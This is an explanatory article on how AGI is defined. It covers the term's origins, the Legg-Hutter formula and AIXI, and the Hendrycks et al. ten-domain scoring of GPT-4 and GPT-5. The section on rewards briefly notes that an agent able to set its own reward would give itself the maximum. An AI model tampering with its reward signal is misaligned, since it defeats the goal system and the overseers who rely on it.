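# Defining artificial general intelligence, and whether language models or planning agents lead to it

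## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This is the definition in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Several companies have said they intend to build such a system. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and therefore about whether a particular system is a step towards it. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both spoke of AGI as having arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists.

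People often conflate the question of whether AI systems of a given design lead to AGI with the question of whether they lead to abilities that could do harm on a global scale. The answer to the first depends partly on what "AGI" means, which is disputed. Specific harmful abilities, such as breaking into the controls of a power grid without help, can be tested by having a program attempt them.

### Two kinds of system

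In an online discussion of AGI in September 2021, participants contrasted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, with MuZero, a game-playing program from the London company DeepMind.

A GPT-style language model is one large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the developers adjust the numbers slightly each time so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Anyone can then use the network by typing the beginning of a text, such as "Dear Mr Hughes, the boiler has been off since Sunday". The network picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs again, until it has written a whole letter asking for a repair date. Nobody programmed it to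 write letters, but to predict how they continue, it has to capture something about boilers, landlords and tact as well as grammar. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers next-word prediction a special kind of task because a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity.

An agent is a system that acts in an environment and receives the results. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. A MuZero-style agent also plans. It learns a world model from experience, which predicts what will follow from an action. Before each move, it uses this model to simulate possible sequences of actions, favouring those that seem best. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou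 and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, compare planning with seeing dark clouds, expecting rain and taking an umbrella. The person needs to predict that the umbrella will keep them dry, but not the pattern of the raindrops. MuZero's model likewise predicts only how good a position is, which action looks best and what reward the last action earned.

Products on sale in 2026 seldom fit only one of the two descriptions, because developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning and use them as agents.

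### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, about an arms race in which machines could build weapons with almost no human labour. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. People get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars, which had always limited what armies and arms factories could do.

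The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel adopted it without much enthusiasm. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The main rival term, "strong AI", implied that everybody else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel admitted that "general" was also flawed, because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others and so can be general only to a degree.

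Gubrud had wanted a word for machines that could replace workers and soldiers, whereas Goertzel and Legg wanted one for an unfashionable research programme.

### What a definition can fix

A definition of AGI can specify what a system can do, how it works inside, or how its use affects the world. Gubrud's definition mixes these. Matching the brain's complexity concerns structure, reasoning with general knowledge is a capability, and usefulness in almost any phase of industry is close to an effect.

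In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions and favored defining AGI by capability. They argued that outsiders can observe what a system does, but there is no agreed method for finding out whether it understands or is conscious. They added that the success of networks that do not learn as people do suggests that a brain-like process is unnecessary. Capability definitions still leave much unspecified, such as which tasks and which people are meant by "the cognitive tasks that people can do". For its own use, METR defines AGI more narrowly as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert would, and complete complicated projects that last for months.

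A structural definition requires a system to work a certain way internally, whatever its test scores. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes definitions based on one unifying mechanism as attractive in theory but fragile in practice, because the mechanism often turns out to be impossible to compute or verify, or too abstract for any observation to count against it. But the instinct behind these definitions is reasonable. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first. Test scores alone don't measure this, since two systems with equal scores may have needed very different amounts of data.

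Learning can count as either a capability or a structural requirement, depending on the definition. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to pick up an unfamiliar task as a capability, which an examiner can check from outside. If a definition also requires the system's own network to keep changing while in use, learning is a structural requirement. Much of the disagreement about language models comes from people meaning different things by learning.

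Effect definitions are based on money or social change. METR lists two that have circulated: $100 billion in profits, and world economic growth of 10%. Both are measurable, but a very capable system might have no effect because the law forbids its use or its owner keeps it in a laboratory. A much less capable one might earn $100 billion because it is cheap and convenient.

The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under definitions based on levels of breadth and skill, psychological testing or efficient learning. It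 could not be judged under economic definitions because evidence that the systems had replaced workers was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure how widespread it is.

Forecasts also depend on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the "full automation of labor", which the report treats as requiring deployment as well as ability, it was 2116. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people who agree on the definition often reach very different conclusions, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

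### Breadth, level and method

Breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The earliest large language models were barely articulate, but they could write about almost any subject.

Morris and colleagues turn this into a grid of level and breadth. Levels run from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than every human. Breadth is either narrow or general. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 was general and emerging. It wrote short essays about as well as a competent adult but was weaker at most other things, and the rating is based on performance at most tasks.

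Two values for breadth may be too few. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this objection and proposed five grades based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. Breadth is also hard to measure with average scores, because a system that answers easy questions in twenty subjects can have the same average as one that answers hard questions in two. For this reason, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that evaluators can properly separate generality from capability only if they define capability relative to task difficulty.

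A general learning method differs from a general trained system, and MuZero is the standard example. DeepMind already had programs that could master board games and others that could master Atari video games, but MuZero was its first single algorithm that could handle both (Fortune, 2020). Yet DeepMind trained it afresh for each game, so each trained copy is narrow even though the method is general. The copy that learned Go cannot play Ms Pac-Man. GPT-3's trained network is itself broad, since it uses the same weights to translate, do arithmetic and write verse. MuZero is therefore more general than GPT-3 if the speaker means the learning method, but not if the speaker means the trained system.

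### Three senses of "a route"

People who call a system a route to AGI may mean that scaling its present design, by adding computation and data, would produce AGI. Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis* describes GPT-3 as a network 117 times larger than its predecessor and far more powerful, and jumps of this kind made the idea persuasive. It is a strong claim, because if AGI requires something that the design cannot acquire at any size, scaling fails however good the trend looks. METR reports that some people expect a few more years of scaling to be enough, while others think fundamentally new approaches are necessary.

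Others mean that the design would be one necessary part of AGI, alongside parts that nobody has yet added. *Building AGI using language models* argues that GPT-3 is not AGI because it has no memory of past interactions and cannot pursue goals. The essay also notes that language encodes information about the entire world, while a Go program's training covers only the board. This suggests that a language model could supply an AGI's knowledge while other components supply memory and goals. But the language model may not be necessary, because another design might learn about the world by acting in it or from video.

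The third meaning is that the system would help people build AGI, whatever design AGI turns out to have. For example, a language model might stop improving on unfamiliar problems however much computation its owner adds, but still write and debug code well. Suppose the owner's researchers use it to run ten times as many experiments, and in one of them they find a learning method that involves no language model and leads to AGI. Scaling the language model did not produce AGI, and the model is not a component of the final design, but it led to AGI in the third sense because it helped the researchers find the method.

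This last sense is too broad unless it specifies how much sooner AGI would come with the tool than without it. Compilers and search engines have also helped AI research, and nobody calls them a path to AGI. METR considers it possible that systems short of AGI will speed its arrival by automating AI research. That could happen even if every criticism of language models as a final design is correct.

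### Danger as a separate question

A globally dangerous capability is one that could cause or enable catastrophic harm across countries, whether or not the system that has it counts as AGI. The severe risks METR lists include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation and the loss of human control over AI systems, and METR adds that systems short of AGI could pose these risks to a lesser degree. Evaluators can turn some of these risks into tasks, such as giving a model software with an unknown flaw and seeing whether it produces a working attack. Legislators and AI companies have begun to write rules around such capabilities without settling what AGI is.

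LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes people who define AI in order to build it from those who want to study its effects or regulate it. It finds that regulation usually works better when it defines AI by impacts and capabilities than by technical form. The review also cites US export controls from the 1990s, which identified sensitive computers by their speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Speed was a proxy for what the government worried about, and it became a worse one as hardware improved, so officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

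Two imagined systems show that whether a system counts as AGI can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The first can do any desk job about as well as the median person in that job, and can learn a new one in the usual time. Morris and colleagues would class it as a "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches most earlier ideas of the term. Suppose only one copy exists, running at human speed on a machine with no network connection, and it processes planning applications for a town council. It would be about as dangerous as a human employee doing the same work. The second system cannot hold a conversation or add up a bill, but given the control software of nearly any power grid in the world, it can produce a working attack. Nobody would call it general, yet a single leaked copy could cause a catastrophe.

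The council's system would no longer be harmless if a hostile owner ran a million copies of it with network access, even though each copy would have exactly the abilities of the original. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that people can copy such a machine without putting each copy through twenty years of education, and that only manufacturing limits the number of copies. An assessment of danger has to consider numbers, access and ownership. Capability definitions deliberately leave these out because they cover what a system could do, regardless of how it is deployed.

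The two questions are also related. A system with a broader range of skills is more likely to have a dangerous one, and the order in which it acquires them matters too. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. The ability to do AI research is relevant to both questions, because it would make a system a route to AGI as a research tool and could also bring other dangerous abilities sooner than anyone had prepared for.

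## Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence

The best-known attempt to define general intelligence without reference to humans is a formula by Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter, who studies the theory of learning agents. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically, producing a formula that assigns a single number to any system that can receive information and act on it. The formula defines intelligence purely by capability, so a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

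### The formula

On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, winning both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and everything else is the environment. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

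The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of play.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 are allowed, so an endless game cannot produce an infinite score.
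- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight it receives.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the environment on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a typical string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

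The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Somebody who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter accept that the simple guess sometimes fails. They imagine a stranger who hands you $10 each time you say "yes" and, in the thirteenth round, shoots you for it. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what you knew. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, since the four numbers themselves do not favour 10 over 58, and preferring 10 means assuming something about what the world is probably like.

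### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others. A generalist earns half the reward in the simplest and the full reward in the others.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |
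| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.250 | 0.157 |

The specialist scores higher, despite being useless in two of the three environments. Suppose that on another reference machine the shortest program for A takes 5 bits and the one for B takes 2. The specialist's total then falls to about 0.031 and the generalist's rises to about 0.267, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

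This is a toy case. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and a specialist usually loses because it gets little reward in all the other simple environments. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess, below a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe.

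The weights also make the score a poor guide to danger. Suppose 1,000 bits were enough to describe the control software of a power grid, which is a very generous assumption. Its weight would be about 9 × 10⁻³⁰², so two agents that differed only in whether they could break into the grid would have practically the same score. A very high score might be a warning, since an agent that learns quickly in most environments might learn to attack this one, but a low score would not show that an agent was safe.

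The formula also does not set a threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score, and suspected that the score might not be especially high, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum. However, it defines AGI by comparison with people, as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

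### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The formula grew out of AIXI, an ideal agent that first appeared in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner, and by construction no agent can score higher on the formula.

The predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out how the probability of a next symbol is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs predicting it. Suppose only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 4, 7 and 7 bits. Their weights are 8/128, 1/128 and 1/128. If the first two predict a 0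 and the third predicts a 1, the probability of a 0 is nine-tenths. When the next symbol arrives, the predictor discards the programs that got it wrong.

AIXI uses a planner to choose actions based on its predictions. For each available action, the planner calculates the expected total reward across all the futures that might follow in every environment still consistent with the evidence, then picks the action with the highest total. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need to plan ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives a much larger one. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

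AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries an unfamiliar action when the information it might gain is likely to bring enough reward later.

AIXI is the best agent on average over all computable environments, but that does not make it the best in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. A purpose-built driving system has built-in knowledge of roads that AIXI would have to learn.

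### Do language models and MuZero supply the two halves?

GPT-3 predicts and MuZero plans, so one might see them as rough versions of AIXI's predictor and planner.

The comparison works better for language models. To predict well, a network trained on sequences from many unlabeled sources has to infer the likely source from the first few symbols and continue as that source would. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe the underlying mathematical result that the predictor with the lowest possible error is a weighted mixture of all the sources, with the weights updated after each symbol. If the sources were all computable processes, weighted by simplicity, that mixture would be Solomonoff induction. This helps explain how a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its network stays fixed, since the examples narrow down what kind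 of text it is continuing.

This has some experimental support. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports that networks trained on the output of programs for a universal machine quickly learned to predict that output, and that larger networks did better. Researchers disagree about whether the same description fits models trained on human text. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues that it does, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title.

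Li and Teng show that a network can closely approximate the ideal predictor on average and still predict badly in a particular environment. If the network's total prediction loss, averaged over all sources, exceeds the ideal predictor's by a small amount, η, its extra error in an environment of complexity K can be as large as roughly η × 2^K. For example, with η at a thousandth of a bit and K at 20, that is about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The proof uses a network that guesses at random for a long stretch after an opening sequence that hardly ever occurs. This barely affects the average, but the network fails every time in an environment that always begins with that sequence. Averaged over environments with the training weights, the extra error is only about η. So a model can do very well on broad benchmarks and badly in rare situations. These are worst-case limits, and nobody can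 calculate η for a real model because the ideal predictor is uncomputable.

The comparison is weaker for MuZero. Its search through simulated futures resembles AIXI's planner, but MuZero also has a predictor, the world model it learns for each game. It is better described as a small, complete agent that handles one environment at a time. Attaching its search to GPT-3 would not produce AIXI, because a planner must predict the effects of its own actions and GPT-3 learned from records of what other people did. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching others can leave out causal information that a decision-maker needs.

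The two halves may not need to be separate. The same report cites work showing that, in principle, the predictor could do most of what AIXI does. It leaves open how far language models learn to plan internally when developers train them with reinforcement learning. It also notes that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the procedure for training a language model, not with the finished model. AIXI never stops learning, while current models still have trouble with continual learning.

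Genewein and colleagues conclude that the theory offers some reason to think current methods could go well beyond human level, but that the arguments are "neither complete nor conclusive". That seems right, because the analogy gives a reason to expect a good general predictor to be a valuable component of AGI but does not show how much computation would be enough, or that scaling alone would supply the other components.

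### Can anyone use a score that nobody can compute?

No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string, you would have to run every shorter program, and some of those never stop. You cannot always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians likewise have a useful definition of randomness, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, and statisticians test for as many patterns as they can. An examiner could estimate the score by running an agent in a sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already done something similar for letter sequences. A typical question is "a, d, g, j", which has the answer "m"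 and a complexity of 9. People have taken the C-Test, with plausible results, but it covers only prediction. Legg and Veness later attempted a practical version of the full measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that the goal itself is not feasible. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. They add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have none left for each one. Legg and Hutter had already answered the first point, because their formula does not weight all problems equally. The weights largely answer the second point as well. They sum to at most 1, so a finite number of simple environments carries nearly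 all the weight, and a finite agent can concentrate on those.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score in a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. One way is to store AIXI's first moves in a table. But the table would be enormous and nobody knows what to put in it, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the formula is of little use to engineers as a target.

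### The choice of reference machine

The reversal in the worked example is a serious problem. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But K is in the exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

This matters less for pure prediction. A predictor that starts with odd assumptions makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the correct answer whatever it guesses. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct, for any computable rule of behaviour such as "do nothing", a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to a single environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule and gives no further reward once it disobeys. An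 AIXI built on this machine obeys as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. Because it doesn't disobey, it never learns that disobeying would not end its rewards. If the rule is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same and performs worse than random guessing.

Some versions of AIXI therefore score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a machine chosen to favor it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can justify choosing a particular machine.

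In 2007 Legg and Hutter had admitted that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. The rigged machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to rule them out. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine raises the same problem when choosing the standard. The requirement may not exclude many rigged machines, either. One that makes AIXI obey the rule whenever the rule's expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs.

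As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training on as much data as possible from sources that people find interesting. This may well work, but it replaces a universal standard with a human choice of what matters.

### Where the rewards come from

Every environment in Legg and Hutter's formula issues rewards, although the real universe does not. They chose rewards because an examiner cannot assume that an agent understands instructions. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret events and issue the reward. The goal system would have to be outside the agent's control, since an agent that could set its own reward would give itself the maximum.

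This makes the formula awkward to apply to GPT-3, which learned to continue text rather than to collect rewards. An examiner could write the rewards into the prompt, but the score would then depend partly on their wording. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the formula also assumes that success in very different environments can be compared and added up. Someone who thinks that composing music and proving theorems are different kinds of achievement, with no common unit, has no reason to accept the total.

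### General with respect to which tasks?

Choosing a reference machine in effect sets how much each task counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every claim of generality involves choosing how much each task counts. In this framework, a system is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. It must satisfy nine conditions, including transfer of skills between tasks, robustness and breadth, which means reaching a pass mark on all but a small, stated fraction of tasks.

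The first theorem is that the same agent can qualify under one distribution and fail under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This is enough to show that the distribution matters, but neither distribution tests breadth, because each contains only one task.

A second theorem shows that this status is fragile. If the agent fails any task, an examiner can make it lose its status by adding more of that task to the exam. Majumdar writes in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes can do this, but the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the agent may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none. It would be disqualified if a task it cannot do made up 6% of the exam, but any change smaller than 5% would leave its breadth intact.

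Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest possible average score equals its score on its worst task if the examiner can choose any distribution over a finite set of tasks. He infers that there is no distribution-independent AGI. But an agent that passed every task in the set would pass under every distribution, so the theorem rules out absolute generality only for agents that fail at least one task.

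The last main result is that no program can examine an agent's code and decide correctly in every case whether the agent is an AGI. Majumdar concludes that an AI system could not reliably certify itself or an improved successor. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to arbitrary programs, including ones that run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If there is a finite number of tasks, each with a time limit, an examiner could in principle simulate every possible run and calculate the answer. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that is right about every agent, and a developer may need to verify just one.

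## Scoring AI systems against human abilities

Every claim of generality depends on a choice of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows its list from psychologists, who have been choosing tasks to test people for more than a century. It defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and level of its abilities. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list.

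The standard is a single person, not the combined knowledge of everyone with a degree. It is still demanding, because full marks represent someone who has mastered every ability on the list, as Hendrycks and colleagues explain. Many graduates would fall short because they can no longer do calculus.

### Ten domains of ten points each

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological theory of intelligence. Researchers gave many tests to many people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. They arranged the abilities they identified in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version has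 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and built ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
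| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
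| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points within each domain are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. In one theory of mind question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. For adaptation, the system has to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, losing the point for adaptation and half the points for induction.

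Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than set an official exam, and they leave testers to use the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore cannot raise the score just by training a model on a known set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept, however, that two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

### Where the missing points were

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 12 of those came from vision, hearing and the kinds of working memory that depend on them. The version of GPT-4 that was scored could neither see nor hear. A text-only language model loses all 20 points for vision and hearing, so it could never score above 80, however much text and computation its developers added. Under this definition, scaling up GPT-3 on text alone could not have produced AGI. This limit comes from the choice of domains and is little evidence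 of how well such a model might reason. A deafblind professor would also fall well short of full marks, though nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence.

The zero for long-term memory storage is more informative. A typical task is to summarise the ending of a novel that the user shared yesterday, or to keep applying a preference the user stated last week. Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither model had any appreciable ability to do this. Developers had fixed both networks after training, so each new session started from the same point. Users compensate by pasting everything relevant into the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. This takes a lot of computation, and it stops working when a task builds up weeks of material. Another workaround is to attach a searchable store of documents.

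Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as memory. But an assistant that writes down an address in the morning and looks it up in the afternoon correctly answers the question "what address did I mention earlier?" Denying it the points means judging how it remembered, so the definition depends partly on how a system is built, although it looks like a pure test of capability. There is a practical reason to deny the points, since a colleague who kept notes but learned nothing from experience would be hard to work with. A tester who accepted the workarounds could give the same product several more points.

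Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort the gaps by how hard they would be to close. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all the gaps. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, an OpenAI model from May 2024 scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Models may lose some of their reasoning points because of weak vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test of visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures.

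The exception is memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, perhaps a way for a model to update its own network as it works. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and later added that newer models had strengthened this view. A system with no memory storage could score at most 90, so the forecast assumes that somebody largely solves the problem.

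The 57% figure is now old. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores that November. Newer models probably score higher, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

The total score doesn't measure progress beyond full marks in any domain. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a successor that proved theorems beyond every living mathematician would gain nothing there. This ceiling also makes the total a poor warning of danger, so Hendrycks and colleagues separately define several other kinds of AI, including one that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on infrastructure, and one that can do all of AI research without people. They write that any of these could arrive before or after AGI.

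### What an average can hide

Adding up scores from ten domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. It still gets nine points for speed, although a system that can't retain anything new may not be generally intelligent.

The total is equivalent to an ordinary average of the ten percentages, and there are other ways to average. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of their reciprocals. When all the scores are equal, the three methods agree. When one score is very low, the geometric mean falls a long way and the harmonic mean falls further. Three invented systems show the effect:

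| Invented system | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in all ten domains | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100% in nine, 1% in memory storage | 90 | 63 | 9 |
| 100% in nine, 10% in memory storage | 91 | 79 | 53 |

The system that forgets nearly everything scores far above the steady one on the ordinary average, but below it on the other two measures. Raising its memory score from 1% to 10% barely changes the ordinary average but increases the harmonic mean from 9 to 53.

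*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied this idea to the published profiles. It uses a family of averages that raise each score to a power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averaged the resulting scores over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score fell from 58% (the published total was 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4's fell from 27% to 7%.

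The argument for a stricter average is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, and lasting learning uses long-term storage, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but a simple sum lets high scores on some abilities offset low scores on others.

Fourati's figures are fragile, though. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine are, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise it to about 39% without any change in GPT-5's abilities. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but two percentages from different tests can easily be close by chance.

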